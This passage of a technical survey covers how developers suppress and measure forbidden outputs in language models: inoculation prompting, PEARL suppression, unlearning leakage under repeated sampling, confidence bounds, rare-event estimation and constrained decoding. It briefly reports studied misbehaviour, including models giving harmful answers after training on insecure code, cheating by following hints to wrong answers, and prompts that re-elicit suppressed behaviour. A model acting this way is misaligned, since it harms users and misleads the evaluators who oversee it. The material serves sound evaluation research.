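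*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) examines which prompts trigger harmful answers after inoculation prompting. In this method, every harmful training example comes with an instruction that asks for the harmful behaviour. The model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction, and the developer then leaves the instruction out. Without any instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model in the study gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.1% when the training instruction was restored.

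Other prompts also brought the behaviour back, including some that looked quite different from the original instruction. To see why, the researchers compared the model's hidden state just before it answered with its average state on the training examples. The closer the two were, the more often the behaviour returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for a larger one. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

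Their other test is closer to a forbidden token class, because the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters. Similarity between hidden states again predicted which prompts brought the capitals back, with correlations of about 0.9, but similarity in wording did not, with correlations of about −0.2. A developer therefore can't find these prompts by looking for ones that read like the training instruction. Kwon and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the hidden state causes the behaviour to return.

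In both studies, the models learned the behaviour during fine-tuning, from data with recognisable features that could later serve as triggers. Models see em dashes in all sorts of text before fine-tuning, so the habit of using them may not have such clear triggers. Still, the studies show that a model can exhibit a behaviour almost never on standard prompts and nearly 50% of the time on others.

### Suppression that lasts

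Fine-tuning doesn't always leave behaviour so easy to recover. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied cases where training a model to show one behaviour also brings out another. The researchers first trained the models against the second behaviour with a method that lowers the probability of examples of it. When they then trained the models to show the first behaviour, the measured rate of the second was 0% in every case. The paper calls this a proof of principle, since the developer has to know about the second behaviour in advance. This limitation matters less to developers who want to ban a particular word, because they already know which word to train against.

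*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) tests how well suppression survives further training. It builds on an earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has already begun a bad answer tends to continue it. The paper's method, PEARL, saves bad answers from the original model, cuts them off at random points, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for recovering from there. This also helps when violations become too rare to sample, because the model no longer has to start a bad answer itself.

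Researchers tested supervised training and PEARL on a version of GPT-OSS-20B that gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time after training on insecure code. Supervised training on safe answers cut the rate to 3.83%, and PEARL cut it to 1.02%. The researchers then trained both resulting models on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code. The rate rose to 14.82% in the model that had received supervised training but stayed below 2% in the PEARL model.

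PEARL did less well on a narrower behaviour, in which the model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a hint to a wrong answer. It cut the rate of cheating from 70.3% to 2.0%, but training on 2,000 new examples of cheating raised it to 21.8%. On a smaller model, ordinary supervised training withstood those examples better than PEARL did. Training on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning also weakened the suppression a little, raising the rate on GPT-OSS-20B from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL and from 5.9% to 11.1% with supervised training.

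There is also evidence that long enough fine-tuning can erase the underlying ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half the forms. The models soon almost stopped writing the missing forms but still understood them in prompts. That understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

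The two changes seem to have different causes. The models stop writing the missing forms because the gradient consistently pushes in that direction. The later loss of understanding comes from random noise in the weight updates, which slowly adds up. Consistent steps move the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while random steps move them a distance proportional to its square root. As this predicts, tripling the learning rate made the models stop writing the forms about three times faster and lose their understanding of them about nine times faster. The understanding faded just as quickly when the researchers switched off the push against forms that were already rare, much as the margin in FTPO does, so pushing the forbidden output down harder is not the cause of that loss.

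A more realistic experiment gave similar results. The researchers trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but at that point it could recover it immediately if French text returned to the training data. After about a hundred steps, its internal representation of French began to break down, and it relearned the language much less easily. Larger models fine-tuned to change how they format code showed the same pattern only in some cases.

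Luo and colleagues could delay or prevent the erasure by adding a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. Many developers keep a model close to its reference model for good reasons, but usually with a KL penalty on the output, which this study didn't test. Erasure would also go further than most bans require. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer only in English would usually still want it to understand a customer who quotes a sentence in French.

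## Measuring what is left: decoding settings, repeated samples and rare events

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the decoder picks the text users see, so the same model can have very different violation rates under different decoder settings. Once violations are rare enough, ordinary testing can no longer count them.

### Temperature

The decoder divides every logit by the temperature *T*, so the odds of sampling a forbidden token rather than the top token are *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>, where *g* is the gap between their logits. The table shows these odds for a gap of 12. The last column gives the chance that the forbidden token appears at least once in 1,000 steps, assuming a two-token vocabulary and the same gap at every step.

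| Temperature | Odds against the top token | Chance of a violation in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4×10⁻¹¹ | 0.000004% |
| 0.7 | 4×10⁻⁸ | 0.004% |
| 1 | 6×10⁻⁶ | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 3×10⁻⁴ | 28% |
| 2 | 2.5×10⁻³ | 92% |

In a real vocabulary, a higher temperature also raises the odds of thousands of other unlikely tokens, which compete with the forbidden one. Suppose the forbidden token is one of 99,999 that all trail the top token by 12 logits. Going from temperature 1 to 2 multiplies each one's odds against the top token by about 400, but its probability rises only from 3.8×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁵, because the 99,999 tokens now share most of the probability. Real vocabularies fall somewhere between these two cases. At temperature 2 the output is mostly nonsense, which is one reason few services use that setting.

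Fine-tuning can make up for a higher temperature by widening the gap between the logits of allowed and forbidden tokens, as ORPO did when it kept OLMo2-7B writing in Korean at a temperature of 1.2. A lower temperature can also make some probabilities round to zero. Gemma 2's cap on the logits prevents this at temperature 1, but a temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap, so in 32-bit arithmetic a token's probability rounds to zero if its original logit is more than about 52 below the highest one.

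### When a cut-off gives an exact zero

Truncation sampling discards unlikely tokens before it samples. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe all such methods with one formula. At each step a rule selects an allowed set *A*, and the decoder samples from

$$q_i = \begin{cases} p_i \big/ \sum_{j\in A} p_j & \text{if } i \in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

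When a decoding setting discards a token, its probability at that step is exactly zero, so drawing more samples cannot produce it there. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p keeps tokens above a set fraction of the top token's probability, and epsilon sampling keeps those above a fixed probability, such as 0.0003.

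Suppose the model gives a comma a probability of 60%, a full stop 25%, a dash 10% and five other tokens 1% each. Top-p at 0.8 discards the dash because the comma and full stop add up to 85%, but top-p at 0.9 keeps it. Min-p discards the dash at 0.2, where the cut-off is 12%, and keeps it at 0.1, where the cut-off is 6%.

Raising the temperature can make the dash possible again. If the decoder applies a temperature of 2 before the cut-off, the three leading tokens have probabilities of about 37%, 24% and 15%. Top-p at 0.8 now has to keep four tokens to reach 80%. The dash is among them, and its chance of being the next token rises from zero to 19%. Top-k would still keep or exclude the dash as before, because temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

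The allowed set also changes with the text. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 discards every other word. After "The", top-p with GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand words, by Hewitt and colleagues' count. Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most probable token, so none of them removes a forbidden token that ranks first.

There is some theory behind truncation, but it covers a different kind of token. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, consider tokens that could never come next in real text. Let *p*\*<sub>*i*</sub> be a token's true probability, and suppose the model never underestimates a token by more than a factor of *e*<sup>δ</sup>, so that *p<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *e*<sup>−δ</sup>*p*\*<sub>*i*</sub>. The true probabilities of the possible tokens add up to 1, so the model gives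 those tokens at least *e*<sup>−δ</sup> in total. That leaves at most

$$1-e^{-\delta}$$

for any impossible token, and a cut-off at this level removes all of them. It will usually remove some possible tokens too.

Em dashes can occur in human writing, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A developer could instead treat the filtered fine-tuning text, which has no em dashes, as the true distribution. But with a cut-off of 0.0003, the guarantee would then hold only if the model never underestimated the probability of any allowed token by more than about 0.03% in any context, including contexts that the filtered text doesn't cover. Nobody could check this, and it is very unlikely to be true.

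Truncation can also hide dashes from testers. If fine-tuning pushes the dash just below the cut-off on every test prompt, testers will see no dashes. A customer who sets top-p to 1 removes the cut-off and may start to see them.

### How small rates add up

If each token of a response violates the ban with probability *p*, the chance of at least one violation in *n* tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

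when *np* is small. A rate of one in a million per token is therefore about one in a thousand per 1,000-token response. To get down to one in a million per response, the developer would need a rate of one in a billion per token.

The first formula assumes that the steps are independent, which they usually aren't. But the chance that a response contains a violation is never higher than the sum of the chances at each step, so *np* is a safe upper estimate if *p* is the average rate per token. When violations cluster, as when one dash makes another more likely, fewer responses contain any for the same average rate.

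When forbidden content is several tokens long, its probability can depend mostly on the first token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that once a model samples the first token of a secret, it often assigns very high probability to the tokens that follow. A ten-token secret may then be almost as likely as its first token. Treating the tokens as independent and multiplying ten small probabilities would greatly underestimate the risk of a leak.

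### Drawing many samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues studied unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget chosen facts. Researchers had mostly tested unlearned models with greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question. But a user can regenerate the answer many times, and a single answer containing one of those facts is enough to reveal it.

Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the worst of *k* sampled answers. If each answer gets a score *S* from 0 (nothing leaked) to 1 (everything leaked), then

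$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

One could estimate this by drawing *k* answers and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot between runs. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number *n*, usually 200, and average over every possible group of *k* answers among them. If *s*<sub>(*j*)</sub> is the *j*-th lowest score, it is the highest in every group that combines it with *k* − 1 of the *j* − 1 scores below it. Counting those groups gives the average as

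$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{j-1}{k-1}\,s_{(j)}$$

It is unbiased, so it is right on average, and it varies less than the simple estimate. If every score is 0 or 1 and *c* of the answers leak, the formula reduces to one minus the share of groups that contain no leak:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 200 answers leak, for example, leak@1 is 1%, leak@64 is 54% and leak@128 is 87%.

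The table gives results at temperature 1 without truncation. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, and an automatic judge decides whether each answer implies the correct one. MUSE-News contains questions about BBC news stories, and its score measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the model's answer. NPO and BLUR-NPO are earlier unlearning methods, and RULE is the team's own method.

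| Model | TOFU, 1 sample | TOFU, 128 samples | MUSE-News, 1 sample | MUSE-News, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.622 | – | – |

The last row complicates the conclusion that these models still remember. That model was retrained from scratch without the facts, so it had nothing to leak, yet its worst answer in 128 scored 0.622. With enough attempts, a model can guess some answers, and the judge may also accept wrong ones. In one MUSE-News example, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The unlearned models gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding but produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples, as did the retrained model.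 Such guesses are false alarms if the developer wants the model to forget, but they are real violations if the developer never wants the number to appear.

The scores also rise more slowly than they would if every question were equally likely to produce a leak. If NPO leaked on each TOFU question 20.6% of the time, the chance of a leak in eight samples would be 84%, but the measured score was 0.476. NPO must therefore leak often on some questions and hardly ever on others, which an average over single samples doesn't show.

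On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost flat as the number of samples grew. This setting is close to greedy decoding because it keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%. With temperature at 0.2 and top-p at 1, leakage rose clearly with more samples. On MUSE-News, both settings affected leakage, but top-p still had the larger effect.

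A score can also stay low because the model has stopped answering. This happened with NPO on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where the score didn't rise with more samples. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth choice, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When asked for free-form answers, it wrote gibberish, which scored zero for leakage.

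### Training on the leaks

RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under Leak@k, uses the samples to improve the training data. It starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning and then repeats a cycle:

1. The current model answers each question about the forbidden facts several times, with sampling switched on.
2. A program scores the answers and adds those that leak to the set of texts to forget. It also adds good answers to the set of texts to retain.
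3. The developer trains the model on both enlarged sets.

The original training set contains only one wording of each fact, while these samples show how the model itself would word it. The method worked very well on TOFU, where its score was only 0.041 after 128 samples and the model did better than any rival on questions about the other authors. On MUSE-News its score of 0.68 was the lowest at 128 samples, but still high. BLUR-NPO did slightly better with a single sample, and RULE's score on material the model should retain fell from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20.

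Reisizadeh and colleagues don't isolate the reason for the difference. TOFU consists of short, uniform facts in question-and-answer form. For MUSE-News, the team had to generate questions from news articles, so the training may have missed some of the facts in the test. Like reinforcement learning, RULE has less to train on as violations become rare in its samples.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) trained the model to have low entropy on forbidden questions, so that nearly all its samples matched the greedy answer. The decoder also switched to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence was above a threshold. In their tests this greatly reduced leakage from sampling, and answers to other questions stayed varied. Adding only the entropy penalty to NPO didn't help when Reisizadeh and colleagues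 tried it. The score at 128 samples was 0.764, compared with 0.745 for NPO alone, though the two teams used different models and measures. The approach also depends on the greedy answer being safe, since a model that confidently repeats a forbidden answer would have low entropy too.

### What a clean test proves

Scholten and colleagues' main contribution is a way to turn a limited number of samples into a bound. For a yes-or-no predicate they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result from 1934. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

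$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. A developer who wants 99% confidence needs 4.6 instead.

The models in the Purple Problem avoided "purple" on all 285 ordinary test questions. By the rule of three, this shows only that they would use the word on less than about 1% of such questions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million samples without the word. If one sample contained it, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million.

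Small counts of punctuation have the same problem. Freeburg found no em dashes in 9,241 words from the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. If dashes occurred independently, a count of zero would rule out only rates above about 0.32 per 1,000 words. The base model's rate was just 0.49 per 1,000.

The bound applies only to the population that the tester sampled. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers to each of 285 prompts and finds no violations in the 285,000 answers. The average violation rate for those prompts is below about one in 100,000. But with only 285 prompts tested, up to 1% of all prompts of that kind could still produce a violation every time. Even a million more answers to the same prompts wouldn't lower that 1% limit, so the tester would need to try new prompts. Even then, the bound wouldn't cover prompts that an attacker optimises, as in the Purple Problem.

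The bound also depends on how answers are scored. If a classifier misses half of all violations, the tester has to double the bound. Scoring answers on a scale from 0 to 1 is more informative than a yes-or-no test but gives a looser bound. For such scores, Scholten and colleagues' bound adds √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)) to the observed share of answers above any chosen level, where *n* is the number of answers and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 1,024 answers, none above the level, this gives 3.8%. The yes-or-no bound would give 0.3% if the tester had fixed the level in advance.

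Their experiments show how much greedy decoding can miss. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on leakage was above 10%. They also drew 1,024 answers to a harmful request from each of three models, and each model's sampled answers were more toxic on average than its greedy answer.

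Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach evaluates single answers and so misses the effect of repeated attempts. That is a fair criticism of its averages, but the bound for a yes-or-no predicate is easy to convert. If one answer to a question violates the ban with a probability of at most *p*, then the probability that at least one of *k* answers does so is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If 200 answers to a question contain no leak, the estimate of leak@128 is zero, but the 95% upper bound is about 85%.

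### Rates too small to count

Three million samples may be affordable for a short answer from a small model, but not for a long task or for a predicate that needs a human judge. Importance sampling can reduce the number. The tester samples from a different model *r*, in which violations are common, and corrects each result by how much more often *r* writes that text than the real model *p* does:

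$$P(\text{violation}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\left[\frac{p(y)}{r(y)}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ violates}\}\right]$$

If *r* breaks the ban in 10% of its answers, and each of those answers is 100,000 times more likely under *r* than under *p*, then *p*'s true rate is one in a million. A few hundred samples from *r* are enough to estimate it. The method requires that *r* can produce every violation that *p* can. A full softmax always meets this requirement because it gives every token a nonzero probability, which is also why it can't enforce a ban.

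In practice the correction factors can vary enormously. If *r* mostly writes crude violations and the real model's violations are subtle, the tester may never sample the texts that matter, and the estimate will usually be too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore tries to keep the unsafe model as close as possible to the original. It creates the unsafe model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the original model's hidden states as it writes. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no violations would only show that the rate is below about 0.6%.

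Developers often already have a less safe version of a model, such as a checkpoint from before safety training. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the logits of the two versions in different proportions. They measure the failure rate in mixtures that fail often and extrapolate the trend to the safe model, which takes about 30 times fewer samples than counting the safe model's failures directly. The estimate is accurate only if the trend continues in mixtures where failures are too rare to measure.

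When a ban is trained in by fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning is an obvious choice for *r*. It produces dashes or names like "Elara" freely, and its probabilities are easy to calculate. But it could work badly after long training, because the two models may then differ in many ways unrelated to the ban.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics that doesn't need a second model. They choose a quantity φ(*y*) to measure in each text, and sample from

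$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)$$

If φ counted forbidden tokens, a negative λ would make texts with many of them more common. The same formula gives the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but here it makes violations easier to find.

Since *p*<sub>λ</sub> can't be sampled directly, the method starts with an ordinary text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that makes the texts follow *p*<sub>λ</sub> in the long run. Dorman and colleagues do this for several values of λ and combine the results, so that the samples range from typical texts to very rare ones. They find the unknown constants *Z*(λ) by solving a set of equations.

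The method was demonstrated by estimating how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. It gives estimates with error bars and covers whole texts. But each text differs only partly from the one before, so thousands of them carry less information than the same number of independent samples. The method also handles only one or a few prompts at a time, and nobody has yet shown that it can be used on a large model with a practical amount of compute.

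### Rare prompts

Even under greedy decoding, a token can be rare because few prompts lead to it. Wu and Hilton studied two ways to estimate how likely a random prompt is to make a given token rank first. Importance sampling over prompts uses gradients to find prompts that favour the token. Activation extrapolation works on the hidden vectors just before the output layer. It splits each vector into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. From 1,000 prompts this makes a million artificial vectors, some of which may rank the token first even if none of the real ones did.

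*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate the probabilities. It treats the two parts of each vector as independent, but in real models they are only uncorrelated.

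Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into several more common ones. It starts with a population of hidden vectors and keeps those that come closest to ranking the target token first. It then copies these vectors, moves the copies at random without letting them drop below the current threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the vectors pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The random moves follow a fitted statistical model of how hidden vectors are distributed, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that model fits.

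Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. A safety team would usually rather overestimate a risk by a factor of ten than underestimate it by the same factor. Wu and Hilton's evaluation reflected this with a loss that, for a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, equals

$$\frac{q}{p}-\log\frac{q}{p}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting the estimates, which requires knowing the true values. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero, with a setting that controls how much more underestimates are penalised. Every loss in the family is a proper scoring rule, so honestly reporting one's best estimate minimises the expected loss.

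When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it usually erred by overestimating. All the models were very small, and the prompts came from artificial distributions, so neither method is ready to certify a commercial model.

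### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast behavior in a much larger deployment. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it contains a violation, rather than recording whether the prompt produced one. A thousand prompts with no observed violations can still have very different elicitation probabilities, and the prompts with the highest are likely to produce the first violations.

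The forecast converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and uses the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the forecast extends this line.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of *e*⁻²⁰, or about 2×10⁻⁹, and the worst in 1,000 has *e*⁻¹⁰, or about 5×10⁻⁵. A test of those 1,000 prompts would almost certainly elicit no forbidden tokens. But the exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, and if this continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 8%.

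Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In one comparison they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This suggests that a model's typical behaviour doesn't predict its worst behaviour well.

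Most of these tests used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which a program can read from the model's output without sampling, so the method is well suited to a banned token. For harmful instructions in any wording, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 answers per prompt. In that smaller experiment, their predictions of whether the worst prompt would elicit such instructions in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

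They also forecast the chance of at least one violation when each prompt gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, the chance of at least one violation is 86%.

The largest deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the method assumes that both contain the same kinds of prompts. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the forecast usually overestimates the risk, but can underestimate it if the deployment includes a rare, failure-prone kind of prompt that the test lacks. For example, if the test had never mentioned the sea, it would have contained no high-risk prompts to extrapolate from for the model that gave harmful answers when a road trip was for fishing.

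*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small part and a large part, forecasts the worst scores in the large part from the small one, and fine-tunes the model to reduce the forecast's error. This improved forecasts on new prompts in a password-guarding game and on toxic messages from real chats, with little or no loss of safety. However, it doesn't make violations rarer, and the large set of prompts still has to contain the unusual ones.

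### What a report on a ban should state

Readers of a statement such as "0% violations" also need to know the class, the predicate, the prompts, the decoder and the number of samples. For house style, a better statement might be: "We sampled one response of up to 1,000 tokens for each of 300,000 randomly chosen customer prompts, at temperature 1 without truncation, and found no em dash or double hyphen. The 95% upper bound on the average rate is one in 100,000 responses." Readers can then work out the risk for any volume of traffic.

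A developer who lets customers change the decoding settings should also report the violation rate at the riskiest settings available. Results from greedy decoding alone can't support a claim about a product that uses sampling. If users can ask the same question many times, the report should give the violation rate for individual prompts, including the worst ones found, and the chance of at least one violation in a stated number of attempts. For classes defined by meaning, it should include how often the classifier misses a violation. It should also give quality scores next to the violation rate, because a model can avoid forbidden tokens while producing gibberish.

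If the developer estimated the rate by importance sampling or forecasting, readers need to know the method, how accurate it was on checkable cases, and whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate. Neither such an estimate nor the rule of three gives a proved bound, and the rule's 95% confidence covers only random sampling error. Results on adversarial prompts should have a separate figure, with a description of the attacker's budget. All of these figures apply only to the weights tested, so the developer has to measure them again after any further training.

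## Blocking the class while text is generated

Since testing can't prove that a fine-tuned model will never break a ban, a developer who needs a guarantee can enforce the ban in the software around the model. The decoder can mask forbidden tokens, track partly written strings, or go back and rewrite after a violation. The system can also check finished responses and discard any that break the ban. If the software works correctly and its test for forbidden text is exact, the ban holds for every prompt, including those an attacker has optimised.

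### Masking tokens

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, give the standard recipe, which the decoder repeats for every token:

1. Work out which tokens the ban allows next.
2. Set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, apply softmax and sample.
3. Update the record of the text so far, because the new token may change what the ban allows next.

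If the model gives a comma 60%, a full stop 30% and a dash 10%, masking the dash raises the comma to 66.7% and the full stop to 33.3%. An attacker's prompt can raise the dash's logit, but the decoder replaces that logit with minus infinity whatever its value. Changing the temperature doesn't unblock the dash, because minus infinity divided by any positive temperature is still minus infinity.

For a ban on token IDs, the list in step 1 never changes. Banning a string is harder, because a decoder that masks only the token for "purple" can still build the word from smaller tokens such as "pur" and "ple". Each of the five gaps between its letters may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to 2⁵ = 32 ways to split the word into tokens, depending on the vocabulary. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds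 of token sequences, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

Masking the standard token makes the other sequences more likely, though they are easy to overlook because the standard sequence was the most likely one in that example. If the model gives "purple" 80%, "pur" 0.1% and other words the remaining 19.9%, masking "purple" raises "pur" to 0.5%. If "ple" nearly always follows, readers will still see the banned word in about one in 200 such places.

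A decoder could instead mask every non-standard token sequence, so that each text can be produced by only one sequence. The same paper gives a fast test for such sequences and reports that excluding them made real text more probable under several models. The developer would still have to look inside tokens. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, "than" is a token, but those letters also appear inside the token "thanks".

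### Following a string with an automaton

A more general solution tracks characters with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one character at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. To ban the string "bad", it needs three working states, one for text that ends in "ba", one for text that ends in "b", and one for all other text. If it reads a "d" while in the "ba" state, the text has broken the ban.

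The decoder can run each candidate token through the automaton, character by character, and mask any token that would complete the string:

| Text so far ends in | "d" | "ad" | "bad" | "dge" | "ker" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither "b" nor "ba" | allowed | allowed | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| "b" | allowed | blocked | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| "ba" | blocked | allowed | blocked | blocked | allowed |

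This covers every token sequence that spells "bad", because the automaton sees only the characters and not how the tokenizer divided them.

Checking 100,000 tokens at every step would be slow. In *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, Koo, Liu and He (2024) do the work in advance. They describe the vocabulary as a transducer, an automaton that reads tokens and outputs their characters, and combine it with the character automaton to get a new automaton that reads tokens directly. During generation, the decoder looks up the current state, masks every token that has no valid transition from it, samples, and moves to the next state. The transducer is the same for every ban, so a developer needs to build it only once per model. Koo and colleagues prove that the construction is correct, and it prepares constraints about 7,000 times faster than an earlier system. In *Tokenization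 as Finite-State Transduction*, Cognetta and Okazaki (2024) extend this approach so that the output also follows the standard tokenization.

The automaton in the table also blocks "badge" and "badly". To ban only the whole word, it would have to allow "bad" and then block a space or punctuation mark after it. But if the response reaches its length limit just after "bad", the text ends with the banned word even though the decoder allowed every token.

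*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with computer-readable data, where a model may keep opening brackets until it runs out of room to close them. The paper's solution works backwards from the length limit to calculate, for each position, which states can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens. The decoder then masks any token that leads to any other state. With a whole-word ban, this would block "bad" in the last position. A ban on the string anywhere in the text doesn't need this step, because cutting an allowed text short can't create a violation.

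### Backtracking and rejection

The Antislop sampler uses backtracking. When a checker finds a violation, the decoder returns to the start of the banned pattern and picks a different token. Because the checker can run after a word is complete, it can distinguish "bad" from "badge". But the system has to hold back the latest text until it passes the check, or users will see words appear and vanish.

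Rejection sampling is simpler. The model writes a whole response, a program checks it, and if the response breaks the ban, the model starts again. This works for any rule that a program can check on a finished text. If a fraction *Z* of drafts pass, the system needs 1/*Z* drafts on average.

Long responses can require a very large number of drafts. If each token has an independent 1% chance of violating the ban, only about 0.66% of 500-token drafts pass, so the system needs about 152 drafts per response on average. An attacker may be able to optimise a prompt so that almost every draft contains the forbidden word. The system then has to give up after a set number of attempts and return an error or a fixed message. The ban still holds, but the service becomes more expensive to run.

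Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that these methods differ mainly in how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back one token, while rejection goes back to the beginning. The distance affects how much computation is needed and which allowed texts the system tends to produce.

### How masking distorts the text

Suppose a model starts its response with A or B, each with a probability of 50%. The next token is "bad" 90% of the time after A and never after B. A mask does nothing at the first token, because neither A nor B is forbidden, so half of all responses still start with A. In those responses, the mask then blocks "bad" and forces the model to continue with one of the other tokens, which together had a probability of only 10%.

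Rejection sampling gives a very different result. Out of 100 drafts, all 50 that start with B pass, but only five of the 50 that start with A do. The system accepts 55% of drafts, and about 9% of the accepted responses start with A. Accepted responses follow the model's own distribution, conditional on a clean response. Masking makes responses that start with A 5.5 times as common as they are in that distribution.

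The distortion gets worse as the forbidden token gets more likely. If "bad" followed A 99.99% of the time, A would start about 0.01% of clean responses, but masking would still leave it at 50%. In general, if *p<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability that the mask removes at step *t* of a response *y*, masking multiplies that response's correct probability by

$$\frac{Z}{\prod_t (1-p_t)}$$

where *Z* is again the share of unmasked drafts that pass. For the clean response that starts with A, this is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5.

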